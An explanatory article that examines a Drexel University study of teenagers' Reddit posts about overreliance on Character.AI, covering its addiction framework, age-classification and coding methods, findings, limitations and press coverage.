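# The Drexel Study of Teenagers' Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots

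## The study, Character.AI and the idea of behavioral addiction

In April 2026 five researchers presented a study of teenagers who had written on Reddit about depending on Character.AI, an app for talking with artificial characters. Mohammad "Matt" Namvarpour, Brandon Brofsky, Jessica Y. Medina and Afsaneh Razi work at Drexel University in Philadelphia, and Mamtaj Akter works at the New York Institute of Technology. They read 318 posts whose writers gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the app for comfort or fun and grown attached to its characters, and now reported lost sleep, falling grades or neglected friends. Across the posts, the researchers found signs of all six components of a widely used model of behavioral addiction. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025) first put the work online in July 2025 as *Romance, Relief, and Regret*. The final paper, *Understanding Teen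 Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2026), came out on April 13, 2026, in the proceedings of CHI, a large conference on how people use computers, held that week in Barcelona.

### Character.AI and other companion chatbots

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that people build or use for ongoing social, emotional or role-play conversation, often in the voice of a character. Besides Character.AI, examples include Replika and Kindroid. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) distinguish companions from task-focused assistants in a follow-up study, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. People use an assistant to get a task done, such as tidying up a spreadsheet, but they use a companion for the conversation itself. The companion takes the part of a friend, mentor, romantic partner or listener. Both kinds of program use much the same technology,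 a large language model that has learned from large amounts of text to produce plausible replies.

On Character.AI, users choose an existing character, such as a film character or an imitation of a celebrity, or make their own, which they can keep private. Some of the teenagers in the study had created a character to be their father. The user and the character then develop a scene or a relationship by exchanging messages, with the character replying in its role. Namvarpour and colleagues described the characters as able to recall past conversations and adapt to the user's emotional state.

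A conversation with a character has no natural end, because the model will keep replying for as long as the user keeps writing. The Drexel authors counted this among the reasons teenagers found it hard to leave. The company also controls what the characters do. It has added content filters, and some users found that characters they had talked to for months had disappeared. Some of the grief in the posts therefore followed a change the company had made, when the teenager had not wanted to stop.

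The company presented all this on its website as "interactive entertainment", a description the Drexel researchers thought too narrow, since people also form relationships with the characters. Psychologists have long used the term "parasocial relationship" for a one-sided bond with a media figure or character who cannot truly return it, such as a viewer's fondness for a television host. A chatbot has no affection to return either, as far as anyone has established, but unlike the host, it answers. Namvarpour and colleagues found no settled category for these bonds in the research literature. Some scholars call them parasocial, others think the term too narrow for a program that responds and remembers, and others study their effects without deciding whether they are relationships at all.

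The team collected posts from January 2023 to early April 2025 on r/CharacterAI, a Reddit forum with more than 2.5 million members. Members complained there about updates and asked one another for advice, usually without giving their real names. The researchers read what teenagers told other users about their chatbots, but did not see the conversations with the chatbots. During that period, Character.AI admitted users from the age of 13, or 16 in the European Union. It introduced strict limits on minors in November 2025, after the study had ended.

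### What counts as a behavioral addiction

A behavioral addiction is a pattern of compulsive, harmful behavior that resembles substance addiction but involves no substance. The behaviors in question, such as playing video games, are ordinary and mostly harmless, so spending many hours on them is little evidence of addiction. Mark Griffiths, a psychologist at Nottingham Trent University in England, proposed that an activity should count as an addiction only if it shows the same features as drug addiction. He named six such features in *A “Components” Model of Addiction within a Biopsychosocial Framework* (Griffiths, 2005).

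- *Salience*: the activity becomes the most important thing in a person's life and dominates thoughts, cravings and conduct. One slot-machine player in Griffiths's research reckoned that in four or five years he had missed six or seven days of play, most of them Christmas days, when he could not get to a machine.
- *Mood modification*: the activity reliably changes how the person feels, whether by giving a "buzz" or by numbing distress. A smoker may use the first cigarette of the morning to get going and the last one at night to wind down.
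- *Tolerance*: the person needs more and more of the activity to get the effect that a little of it once gave. A gambler raises the stakes because the old bet no longer thrills.
- *Withdrawal*: unpleasant feelings or physical symptoms follow when the person stops or suddenly cuts down. Someone who has just given up gambling may sleep badly and snap at the family.
- *Conflict*: the activity causes trouble with other people, with work, school or hobbies, or within the person, who wants to cut down and cannot. A student who skips revision to play a game, argues with a parent about it and feels guilty afterward has all of these at once.
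- *Relapse*: after a break, the person slides back into the old pattern, often at full strength. The former smoker who accepts a few cigarettes is soon smoking as much as before.

Tolerance is perhaps the hardest of these to picture without a drug, but Griffiths had tried to measure it in an experiment with slot-machine players. Heart rates rose by about 22 beats per minute during play in both regular and occasional gamblers. Afterward, the regular players' heart rates began to fall at once, while the occasional players' heart rates stayed high. Griffiths took this to mean that regular players had to play faster or more often to keep the same excitement.

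His standard is demanding because all six components must be present before he calls a behavior an addiction. He would call an activity an enthusiasm, however many hours it takes, if the person can drop it without ill effect or if it disturbs nothing else in their life. In his words, "healthy enthusiasms add to life whereas addictions take away from it". The Drexel team found the six components spread over hundreds of posts by different people, which is a weaker result than finding all six in a single person.

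"Loss of control" is not a separate item on the list. Griffiths (2013), in *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?*, explained that he counts it as one form of conflict and does not require it, since some workaholics seem addicted to their work without ever having tried to do less of it. In the same article he distinguished people who are addicted to an activity because they love it from people who use it to escape another problem, such as depression. He called the second kind a secondary addiction and argued that it is easier to treat, because the behavior should fade once someone deals with the underlying problem. A teenager who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness would fit the second description better, if "addiction" applies at all.

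Griffiths's model is used by researchers, while clinicians make diagnoses using either the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 (the current text revision is DSM-5-TR) or the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Both manuals recognize gambling disorder, but they differ on video games. According to the review *Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions* (2025), ICD-11 includes gaming disorder, while DSM-5 lists "Internet gaming disorder" only as a condition that needs further research. Researchers also discuss compulsive shopping and problematic social media use as possible behavioral addictions.

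The two bodies also use different criteria for disordered gaming, and both sets differ from Griffiths's six components. The American Psychiatric Association's *Internet Gaming*, a guide for the public, gives provisional criteria under which a diagnosis would require at least five of nine symptoms within a year, along with significant impairment or distress. The symptoms include withdrawal, tolerance and gaming to relieve bad moods, but also some outside the six components, such as lying to relatives about the hours spent. WHO's *Addictive behaviours* (2020) requires impaired control over gaming, a growing priority for gaming over other interests, and continued or increasing play despite the harm. The pattern must seriously impair some important part of life and would normally have lasted at least 12 months. The WHO definition does not include tolerance or withdrawal. A teenager could therefore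 meet one of these standards but not another.

Chatbot use appears in neither manual. The American proposal covers only gaming and expressly excludes social media, smartphones and general internet use. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) reviewed 48 publications and confirmed that no condition related to chatbots is an established disorder in DSM-5-TR or ICD-11. Vasiliu instead proposed a three-level pyramid. The base is problematic use, which causes distress or impairment. The next level is dependence, in which a person relies on the chatbot and feels a need for it but does not necessarily lose control. Vasiliu reserves the term addiction for the top level, a severe and persistent pattern with tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite harm.

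The absence of chatbot addiction from the diagnostic manuals is only weak evidence against it, because the scientific literature on it goes back only to about 2024 and the evidence may not have had time to build up. The WHO added gaming disorder to ICD-11, released in 2018, after clinics in many countries had already begun treating people for it. The evidence for chatbot addiction is not strong so far, however. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) reported on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots that fell short of showing a distinct behavioral addiction.

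### From "overreliance" to "addiction"

The Drexel researchers call a teenager's chatbot use "overreliance" when the teenager describes it as excessive, hard to control or harmful to daily life. In the 2025 version, Namvarpour and colleagues introduced the phenomenon as "digital addiction (referred to in this paper as overreliance)" and explained that they were avoiding the word "addiction" because of its stigma. They also cited researchers who doubt that scales modeled on substance abuse suit chatbots, and in the final paper they wrote that they had tried to avoid diagnostic framings. Still, the term began as a gentler name for something they examined with a model of addiction, and some of the teenagers called themselves addicted.

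Drexel University (2026) announced the study on April 13 in a press release, *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*. Its subheading used the phrase "addiction-like behavior", and the text described attachments that had become as hard to break as an addiction. Namvarpour said in the release that the patterns of conflict, withdrawal and relapse suggested "more than just frequent or enthusiastic use". This wording is stronger than "overreliance" but is not a diagnosis.

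The release also gave a short definition of each component, but its definition of salience departed from Griffiths's. It described salience as a deepening emotional attachment to the bots "in place of people". For Griffiths, salience means that an activity has taken over a person's thoughts and days, and a person can be very fond of something without that happening. The release's reading came from the researchers, who had sorted posts about attachment under salience. But a reader who knows the components only from the release will find them easier to satisfy than Griffiths intended.

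Press coverage of the study varied in caution. On April 14 the news site The Brighter Side ran a fairly cautious story, Cohen's *Rising dependence on AI chatbots sparks concern among teens*, with a photo caption saying that "some teens may form unhealthy dependence". Two days later the technology site Futurism published Wilkins's *Teens Alarmed at What AI Is Doing to Their Minds*. Wilkins kept addiction out of the headline but wrote that users sometimes showed "signs of intense addiction", and called the study a "wide-ranging survey of hundreds of Reddit posts", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for a survey of teenagers. The university's own notice of the coverage, *Teens Alarmed at What AI Is Doing to Their Minds* (2026), more carefully described teenagers as "reporting feelings of addiction", which is close to what the posts can support.

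The summary at the top of Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots* was bolder, claiming that the chatbots were "crossing the line into behavioral addiction" and that the dependency resembled substance abuse. The university had written that about a quarter of the posts suggested use for emotional or psychological support, but the site's editors changed this to "roughly 25% of teens" in their list of key facts. The posts came from people who had gone to a forum to write about their dependence on one app, so the figure can't be applied to teenagers in general. The press release may have contributed to the confusion by opening with an estimate that more than half of American teenagers regularly use companion chatbots, which measures use rather than dependence.

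The strongest wording about the study appeared in a database of reported AI harms run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The entry is titled *Study Finds AI Chatbots Causing Addiction-Like Harm Among U.S. Teens*. Its text, which the site labels as AI-generated, extends the finding to Replika and Kindroid, two apps that the press release had mentioned only as examples of companion chatbots. It classes the matter as an "incident", in which harm has occurred, rather than a "hazard", on the ground that the study confirms that use of the systems "directly led" to the harm. The study could not confirm this, because it relied on accounts by teenagers who mostly already believed that the app was hurting them, and it had no comparison group. It could not establish, for example, whether the chats had disrupted a teenager's sleep or whether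 a teenager who was already sleeping badly had gone looking for someone to talk to. The entry carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

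## How the posts were found and coded

Namvarpour and colleagues selected 318 posts from a very large forum, and most of the limits on their findings come from how they selected them. They used PullPush, a service for searching Reddit's past posts, to collect posts made on r/CharacterAI between January 1, 2023, and April 8, 2025. They then kept the posts that contained certain words, starting with "addict\*", "dependant", "dependent", "obsess\*", "attach\*" and "rely\*". The asterisk stands for any ending, so "addict\*" finds both "addicted" and "addiction". After reading some of the results, they added terms that kept recurring in the relevant posts: "quit", "social life", "craving", "unhealthy", "escaping" and "I can't live without". They avoided the word "addict" themselves but searched for it because the teenagers used it.

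Several of these words also have harmless uses, so the search would have matched posts about attaching a screenshot, quitting a game or being obsessed with a new film character. It would also have missed a teenager's post that read "I'm on it until 4 a.m. every night and I'm failing math," because it contains none of the search words.

The search found 6,133 posts. The researchers wrote that they removed 746, including 428 duplicates and 170 that Reddit had marked as removed or deleted, and that 5,535 remained. But removing 746 posts would leave 5,387. The duplicates and the removed or deleted posts add up to 598, and removing those would leave 5,535. The figure of 746 is therefore probably a mistake, and nothing later in the study depends on it.

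| Step | Posts left | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 6,133 | – |
| Removing duplicates and deleted posts | 5,535 | 90% |
| Keeping posts that a language model judged to be by teenagers | 497 | 9% |
| Removing irrelevant posts by hand | 318 | 64% |

The 318 posts came from 291 accounts. Of these, 268 contributed one post each, and the other 23 wrote the remaining 50, or about two each, so a few prolific users did not dominate the sample.

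### The age classifier

After the search, filtering by age removed by far the most posts. The team wanted posts by 13- to 17-year-olds because Character.AI had been changing its policies for minors. Reddit does not display its users' ages, so the researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to infer them from the posts.

The researchers instructed the model to be strict and to accept only posts with "very high certainty". The model first had to pick out explicit clues to the writer's age, such as a stated age, a reference to school or an experience typical of the teenage years, while ignoring slang, dramatic language and an informal tone. It then had to score each clue from 1 to 5 for how strongly it pointed to a teenager, and set aside any that scored below 4. Finally, it had to answer yes or no and give a short justification. The prompt included four sample posts with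 the right answers. For example, the answer was yes for a writer who had just started high school at sixteen, and no for one who wanted more time between work and family obligations.

The rule for the final answer was looser than the opening instruction. The model was told to answer yes if several strong clues agreed, or if the post either stated the writer's age or merely suggested that the writer was a teenager. In the abstract of the final paper, Namvarpour and colleagues described the users as having "self-disclosed as 13-17 years old". That is accurate for someone who writes "I'm 14", but the prompt also accepted posts whose writers had only implied their age. An 18-year-old in the last year of high school might have been included, and so might a college student who calls college "school". One quoted writer had dropped out at 15 and then seen "countless therapists", so it is unclear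 how old that person was when writing.

To test the model, the first author labeled 100 random posts as written by a teenager or not, and compared his labels with the model's. The result was a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

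The correction for chance matters here because teenage posts were rare. The model accepted 497 of the 5,535 posts, or 9%, so a random sample of 100 would contain about nine that it accepted. If the human rater also accepted nine, a model that rejected every post would have agreed with him on 91 of the 100, but its kappa would have been zero.

Because teenage posts were so rare, the kappa of 0.74 is less solid than a test on 100 posts might suggest. Suppose that the model and the human each accepted nine posts. If each had picked nine at random, they would have agreed on about 84 of the 100, nearly always by both rejecting a post. A kappa of about 0.74 would require them to agree on about 96, with both accepting about seven posts and the two disagreeing on about four. One more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.7, and one fewer would have raised it to just over 0.8. These figures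 are estimates based on the overall rate, and the random sample may have held somewhat more or fewer than nine teenage posts.

Researchers can get around this shortage by testing equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of posts about AI companions on forums for parents and teenagers, used a language model to select relevant posts. The researchers then checked 100 posts that the model had accepted and 100 that it had rejected, and reported a kappa of 0.823. That score is not directly comparable with the Drexel team's, because the model classified posts by relevance instead of age and because kappa tends to be higher when the two groups are equal in size. But the score is based on many more positive cases. Namvarpour and colleagues at the Drexel lab later tested a similar age classifier on 1,000 posts and found a kappa of 0.771, which makes it less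 likely that the lab's first result was a fluke.

The team also compared repeated runs of the model, since language models can give different answers to the same question. The kappa between runs was 0.95, which shows that the model was consistent, though a model can make the same mistake every time. Its agreement with the first author also doesn't establish anyone's real age. Both relied on the same sort of clues in the same posts, so an adult who convincingly posed as a 15-year-old would have been misclassified by both.

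A strict classifier also misses some teenagers. Many write about a chatbot without mentioning school or their age, and their posts would have been among the 5,038 that the model rejected. For a study of what teenagers say, missing some of their posts is probably better than including posts by adults, which would be false examples. But because of the missed posts, 497 is not an estimate of how many of the 5,535 posts came from teenagers.

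The researchers then read the posts closely and discarded another 179, more than a third of those the model had selected. They described these posts only as "irrelevant". Some may have been by adults, but others may have been jokes, complaints about the app or remarks about somebody else's habits, so the 179 is not a count of the model's errors about age.

### Coding the posts

The team used thematic analysis on the remaining posts, labeling what the posts said with short codes, such as "describing act of relapse", and grouping the codes into themes. They wanted to find out why the teenagers had started using Character.AI, how far their descriptions matched behavioral addiction, and why they had stopped or cut down.

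For the first and third questions, Namvarpour and colleagues used open coding, which means they developed the labels from the posts instead of starting with a list. The reasons for starting included loneliness, boredom and coping with stress. For the second question, they took the six main headings from Griffiths's components model and developed codes from the posts to go under each one. Tolerance, for example, was one of the model's headings, but the researchers decided what counted as a sign of it.

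Suppose a 15-year-old writes, "Deleted the app last night, reinstalled it before school. I haven't drawn anything in months." The first sentence would get the code "describing act of relapse", under relapse. The second would get "withdrawal from hobbies", which the team placed under conflict rather than withdrawal because the chatbot has pushed out something the teenager used to enjoy. One post can thus count toward two components. In the 2025 version of the study, the team applied the codes for the addiction question 394 times across the 318 posts.

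That version had 27 codes: five for starting, 18 for signs of addiction and four for stopping. The 18 were spread unevenly over the six components, with six for conflict and five for salience but only one each for relapse and mood modification. A component with more codes gives a post more ways to qualify, so the number of posts under each component partly reflects how finely the team divided it. A low count can also mean only that few teenagers mentioned something. Someone asking for help with quitting, for example, may see no need to explain that the chats were comforting.

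The researchers met repeatedly to clarify definitions, merge overlapping codes and settle disagreements. The first author then applied the final codebook to all 318 posts. They reported kappa for the guess about age, but no agreement score for this later coding, on which the main findings rest. Discussion can clarify definitions, but it does not show whether a second person working alone would have labeled the posts the same way.

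Some of the coding choices were close. "Obsessive use" belonged to salience and covered teenagers whose days were dominated by the app, with persistent thoughts about it and strong urges to return. "Prioritizes CharAI over everything else" belonged to conflict and covered those who neglected other things for the app. A post about skipping meals to keep chatting could reasonably go under either. If a second person coded the posts, large differences between the components would probably remain, but small ones might not, such as the gap between the 15 posts coded for relapse and the 13 coded for mood modification.

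The researchers disclosed that all five of them came from computer science and the study of how people use computers, and that none had formal training in psychology. In the 2025 version, they said this was why they applied an established model of addiction without adapting it, since they did not want to reinterpret clinical ideas outside their field. Matching teenagers' sentences to the model's six headings still required some psychological judgment.

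The university's review board, which vets research on people, decided that the project was not human-subjects research because the posts were public and the team did not contact the teenagers who wrote them. In their later study of Reddit posts, Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledged that public availability does not settle every concern about consent or about what users expect to happen to their words. For the 318 posts, the team left out usernames and paraphrased the passages it quoted so that nobody could find a teenager by pasting a sentence into a search engine. The quotations in the paper are therefore close to what the teenagers wrote but are not their exact words, so little can be concluded from a particular phrase.

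### What the sample rules out

A post reached the final 318 only if its writer used Character.AI, posted about it on one English-language forum, used one of the search words and gave some hint of being a teenager. Drexel University's press release accurately described the sample as users who "had specifically posted about their dependency and overreliance". The sample can't show how common overreliance is, because a teenager who chats for half an hour and goes to bed has little reason to write a post containing "unhealthy" or "craving". Sixty of the 318 posts (19%) express frustration at being unable to stop, but the researchers had selected the posts for this kind of trouble.

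It is harder to say whether the posts describe more or less severe overreliance than is typical. The researchers noted that their data may overrepresent people who had recognized a problem and were willing to discuss it in public. Teenagers who were just as dependent but had not thought much about it, or were too ashamed to post, would be missing. The age filter may also have had an effect, since people who give their age in a post about a chatbot may do so because it is part of their worry, for example if they feel that 15 is too young to be spending whole days this way.

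The choice of search words also affects comparisons within the sample. "Feeling attached to bots" was the second most common of the 18 addiction codes, with 43 posts, and "attach\*" was one of the search terms. Another 36 posts asked for advice on how to quit, and "quit" was a search term too. If the team had searched for "lonely", "grades" or "sleep" instead, it would probably have found many of the same complaints in different proportions. It is also unsurprising that all six components of the addiction model appeared, because the team searched for "craving", "quit" and "addict" and then sorted the results under that model's headings.

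The team coded only the teenage posts, so its results cannot show that teenagers are more prone to overreliance than adults, or that heavy users are worse off than light ones. A comparison group could have come from the 5,038 posts that contained the same search words but that the model had not accepted as teenage. Many of these were presumably by adults. Coding a few hundred of them could have given a rough idea of whether teenagers describe their reliance differently from older users, although some of the writers would have been teenagers who did not mention their age.

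For a related reason, the study can't establish cause and effect. Most accounts appear only once in the data, so the study has no record of how those writers were doing before the chats began.

Namvarpour and colleagues defended Reddit as a source by arguing that people post there anonymously and when they choose. This should make them less likely than people in surveys and interviews to misremember or give answers that make them look good. The point about anonymity is persuasive. A 14-year-old may find it much easier to tell strangers about a chatbot girlfriend than to tell a researcher, particularly if a parent has had to sign a consent form. The point about memory holds for some posts more than others. Someone who writes on the night a favorite character disappears is describing a fresh feeling, but many posts look back over months of use, and memory can distort those as easily as interview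 answers. People may also exaggerate on Reddit to be funny or get a response, and the team could not ask them what they meant.

The authors also defended their sample by pointing to the study's purpose, which was to learn what kinds of experience teenagers describe. That does not require a representative sample. A single clear account of deleting and reinstalling the app is enough to show that some teenagers report doing so. The authors conceded that they might have missed relevant posts but said that their analysis had reached "theoretical saturation", the point at which further reading adds nothing important to the themes. This is a reasonable standard for such work, but it applies only to the kind of posts they collected. Even after more posts containing "quit" and "unhealthy" stopped adding anything new, teenagers who never use those words might have something different to say.

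The researchers also noted that they studied only one platform, and that companion apps with other designs or rules may produce different patterns. They read only English posts because English was the language they all spoke fluently, which they said could hide cultural differences. They had no verified information about the writers, so they could not compare younger teenagers with older ones, or girls with boys. They said the addiction model might have oversimplified what the teenagers felt, and suggested testing it against theories of attachment and parasocial relationships. They recommended future surveys and interviews that include teenagers who use chatbots casually or happily. In the press release, the team also recommended studying users of other chatbots and posts from outside Reddit.

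## What the teenagers wrote

### Why they started

Most of the teenagers did not explain why they had started using Character.AI. Among those who did, Namvarpour and colleagues found five kinds of reason. Three concerned emotional support: coping with stress or hardship (39 of the 318 posts), loneliness (24) and help with mental health problems (13). The other two were wanting a creative outlet (10) and boredom (8). These counts add up to 94, and a post could give more than one reason, so at least 224 posts (70%) gave no reason that the researchers coded.

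Of the 94 reasons the researchers coded for using the app, 76, or about four in five, were emotional or psychological support. Drexel University reported support as about a quarter of posts and creative activities or entertainment as just over 5%, but those are shares of all 318 posts, including the 70% whose writers gave no reason. A reader could easily conclude from them that most teenagers had come to the app for something other than support.

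The teenagers who wanted support often described something missing from their lives. One needed to talk but lacked the courage to open up to anyone they knew. Another listed the roles a single character had played for free, including therapist, friend, partner and listener. A third had created a "green flag" father (slang for someone who shows signs of being good for you) and found the character comforting. Someone else asked the forum whether it was healthy to rely on bots for guidance that parents were not giving.

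Teenagers who used the chatbots for fun or creativity liked making up stories with their own characters without having to write every word themselves. One was working on a fan manga that followed a story from the chats. Another got hooked on chatbots that imitated celebrities, enjoyed imagining conversations with an idol, and later made private characters. For one teenager, the difficulty was that there were always new ideas and more to create.

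The Drexel study concluded that teenagers who came to overrely on chatbots were more likely to give emotional reasons for starting than playful ones. That is true of the posts, but it does not show that lonely teenagers are more likely than bored ones to become overreliant. Someone describing a dependence to strangers has more reason to mention loneliness than boredom, because loneliness helps explain it.

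The researchers also seem to have counted some reasons for continuing to use the app as reasons for starting. Several of the teenagers they quoted described what the app did for them in the present tense, including one who called it an outlet and used it to escape from everything. In their analysis of tolerance, the researchers counted 13 posts by teenagers whose use had begun casually or as a joke, more than the eight who mentioned boredom. Playful beginnings were probably somewhat more common than in the first set of counts.

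### The six components

The table lists the 18 addiction codes under Griffiths's six components, starting with the component that came up most often.

| Component | What the teenager described | Posts | Share of 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Frustration with their own use | 60 | 19% |
| Conflict | Putting the app before everything else | 40 | 13% |
| Conflict | Worry about whether their use was normal | 27 | 8% |
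| Conflict | Shame | 18 | 6% |
| Conflict | Giving up hobbies | 16 | 5% |
| Conflict | Concern from family or friends | 10 | 3% |
| Salience | Attachment to characters | 43 | 14% |
| Salience | Obsessive use | 30 | 9% |
| Salience | Using characters to fill an emotional gap | 25 | 8% |
| Salience | Losing relationships and becoming more isolated | 24 | 8% |
| Salience | Treating a character as a companion or real person | 22 | 7% |
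| Withdrawal | Distress or frustration over updates | 22 | 7% |
| Withdrawal | Trying similar sites | 6 | 2% |
| Withdrawal | Thinking about the app after quitting | 5 | 2% |
| Tolerance | Use that started out innocently and grew | 13 | 4% |
| Tolerance | Needing more time or deeper involvement | 5 | 2% |
| Relapse | Quitting and returning | 15 | 5% |
| Mood modification | Using the app to feel better | 13 | 4% |

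One post could have several codes, so adding up a component's codes does not give the number of teenagers who described it. The six conflict codes total 171, but the number of posts with at least one of them could be from 60 to 171. The range is 43 to 144 for salience, 22 to 33 for withdrawal and 13 to 18 for tolerance. Relapse and mood modification had one code each, so their counts of 15 and 13 are exact. Conflict and salience were the two most common components regardless of overlap, but tolerance may or may not have been more common than relapse.

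Much of the conflict was within the teenagers. In 60 posts, they were frustrated by what they considered excessive use, and often by their failure to stop. One hated what the app had done to them and wanted at least a break, but expected to "go crazy without it". A 14-year-old said their life was going to change immediately, because the app took up hours and had distorted their self-image. In another 27 posts, teenagers wondered whether their use was a problem and often wanted reassurance. Some doubted that there was anything to feel guilty about, and one asked why something that brought joy should be bad.

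Shame came up in 18 posts, often along with secrecy. One teenager never mentioned how much they used the app because they expected other people to judge them. Concern from family or friends came up in only 10 posts. Perhaps few people around these teenagers knew about the chats, though some teenagers may have left out a parent's complaints.

In 40 posts, teenagers also described putting the app ahead of other activities. One spent breaks and lunch at school on it, as well as all their time at home, and had skipped classes to chat. In 16 posts, teenagers said they had given up hobbies. One had stopped drawing and no longer read or wrote fan fiction, and resented having given all those ideas to "a soulless bot" instead of putting them on paper. But the app had inspired another teenager to make fan art.

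Under salience, the most common code was attachment to the characters, with 43 posts. One teenager had considered a character their girlfriend for months and thought about her all day. In the 25 posts about filling an emotional gap, one teenager had started chatting after a breakup. Another, whose parents often seemed to dislike them, felt steadier after talking to parental characters. "Obsessive use", with 30 posts, is closest to Griffiths's idea of salience as preoccupation with an activity.

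Teenagers wrote less about withdrawal, and mostly in connection with changes to the app. Of the 33 times the researchers applied a withdrawal code, 22 concerned updates and only five concerned lingering thoughts after quitting. One of those five may have been the teenager who had deleted the app but still thought about the characters every day and felt guilty for abandoning them. Another felt anxious when offline and missed the bot, but felt bad during the chats because the characters were fake.

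Some of the updates that upset teenagers removed characters. Character.AI told Futurism that it removed characters that broke its rules or infringed copyright, and that it had recently taken down a group of them. Most bots named "Sirius Black", after the *Harry Potter* character, were gone, but one called "Sirius Orion Black" still worked. A near copy would not have been much help to a teenager who missed a particular character, because it would have had no record of their conversations.

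One teenager in the Drexel sample was hurt by losing several favorite characters, despite believing that the dependence had been very unhealthy. Another had built "a whole life story" with a favorite bot and asked whether it was healthy to cry because he was down. A third had been pleading with their "lover" not to leave and was afraid to sleep in case he was gone by morning, writing that both of them were terrified. The chatbot replies in character, so it had presumably been producing frightened messages.

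Of the 18 codes for tolerance, 13 concerned use that began innocently and became more serious. One teenager used the app occasionally at first, then every day as they sank into depression. Their growing need may explain the extra hours, even if the chats were as satisfying as before. Only five posts received the code for needing more time or deeper involvement to stay satisfied, which is closer to what tolerance means for a drug.

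The 15 posts about relapse described quitting and coming back, sometimes repeatedly. A 15-year-old who felt they should be out living their life kept reinstalling the app shortly after trying to quit. Another teenager had deleted it countless times and always reinstalled it when feeling low. Some teenagers posted during a break from the app to ask how to avoid going back.

Mood modification came last, with 13 posts. One teenager mostly had the bots offer comfort and say they believed in them. The count is low partly because of how the researchers organized their questions. Under the question about starting to use the app, they had already counted 39 posts as "coping mechanism", a code for teenagers who used the app to manage stress or distress. That is much the same behavior as mood modification. If the researchers had counted those 39 posts under both questions, mood modification would have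 come third among the components instead of last.

### Sleep, school, friends and hours of use

The Drexel study reported lost sleep, academic decline and strained relationships as consequences of heavy use. Only strained relationships had their own code, with 24 posts. Sleep and grades came up within broader codes, such as putting the app before everything else, so the study does not count how many teenagers reported either problem.

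One teenager described lying in bed absorbed in the stories, skipping meals and sleeping badly. Another remembered getting straight A's and feeling confident about any project, but had since lost the motivation to do anything. A third regretted having stopped answering the friend who had first shown them the app. Some had come to prefer talking to bots over real people, including one who tried to quit and felt empty. These heavy users believed the app had caused their problems, though some of the problems may have begun before they started using it.

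A few teenagers also reported how long they spent on Character.AI. One wrote of 89 hours of screen time in one week, or nearly 13 hours a day. The researchers treated this as a sign of growing use of the app, but a phone's screen-time total can include other apps, and it is unclear from the quoted sentence whether the teenager meant the whole phone or Character.AI alone. Another teenager recalled spending more than ten hours a day on the app.

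For comparison, Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said average use was 80 minutes a day, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. That is a little over nine hours a week, so 89 hours would be almost ten times the average. Namvarpour and colleagues also wrote that teenagers often reported "exceeding 15+ hours on the platform", but did not say over what period. Fifteen hours a week would be about 60% above Anand's average, while fifteen hours a day would leave nine hours for sleep, school and everything else.

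### Why they stopped or cut down

The third question was why teenagers stopped using the app or used it less. The researchers counted 40 posts in which teenagers had realized that their use was harming them, 36 that asked for advice on quitting, 18 about a new social life and 17 about irritation with the app's content filters. The first two groups included teenagers who were still using the app, so these counts do not show how many of the writers had stopped.

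Teenagers often realized the harm when they noticed how much time had gone by. One had quit a week before writing, after spending a whole summer talking to AI instead of getting closer to a real romance. Another did not want to look back on being 17 and remember only chats and scrolling through Reddit. Several were embarrassed at the thought of telling future friends about the chats. One was too nervous to ask real people for the kind of attention a romantic partner, parent or best friend gives, so they chose characters in those roles, but felt more isolated because it was only AI.

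In *You Need to Drop the App*, Namvarpour, Mhetras and colleagues (2026) studied the replies to 144 Reddit posts by self-identified teenagers about overreliance on Character.AI. They examined 973 comment trees, each made up of a comment and the replies beneath it. Most offered information or emotional support, though some people were dismissive or mocking. Posts about excessive use or withdrawal tended to attract practical advice, while teenagers who had relapsed more often received reassurance and encouragement. The study does not establish whether the advice helped anyone quit.

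Eighteen teenagers needed the chatbot less after they made friends, went back to school, started a job or began a relationship. One no longer felt much of an urge to use the app after spending more time with friends. Another saw no reason to role-play with a bot after getting a boyfriend, since this was "the real thing". Some never decided to quit but used the chatbot less as they spent more time with other people, which fits the idea that they had been using it to make up for a lack of company.

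The 17 teenagers who complained about filters left because the product had become worse for them. One quit after the app began blocking even hugs. Another had once spent more than ten hours a day on it but lost interest after the company restricted violent content. Others blamed bugs, missing characters and filters that sometimes rejected a simple "hi".

Character.AI had introduced some of its restrictions to protect minors. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that the company had started directing users under 18 to a separate model designed to prevent romantic or suggestive exchanges. But when 404 Media looked into complaints that the bots' conversations had changed, many of those complaining said they did not use the bots for erotic role-play. A company spokesperson suggested that some users might have come across a test version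 of the app.

A teenager who leaves over filters may still be lonely. Namvarpour and colleagues wrote that restrictions pushed teenagers off the platform without addressing the needs that had brought them there. Such a teenager might move to a less restricted app, and six posts mentioned trying similar sites. A teenager who leaves after making new friends has less reason to look for a replacement, at least while the friendships last. The study did not follow the writers after they posted, so it cannot show which group stayed away longer.

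The researchers also interpreted annoyance with the app in two ways, counting being upset by updates as a sign of withdrawal (22 posts) and finding the app "too censored" as a reason for stopping (17). A teenager who complained about a new filter and then left could have received both codes. Some of these complaints may have reflected distress at losing a character, while others may have been ordinary irritation at changes to a favorite product.

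### How the authors distinguished chatbots from games and social media

Namvarpour and colleagues argued that overreliance on a companion chatbot differs from overuse of games or social media, which they associated with competition, cycles of reward and the wish for other people's approval. A player may keep going to reach the next level, for example, and someone who posts a photo may keep checking for likes. The teenagers on Character.AI were instead having long two-way conversations with characters that could recall earlier exchanges, adapt to their moods and simulate intimacy. The researchers thought these qualities made overreliance harder to separate from a relationship that felt real.

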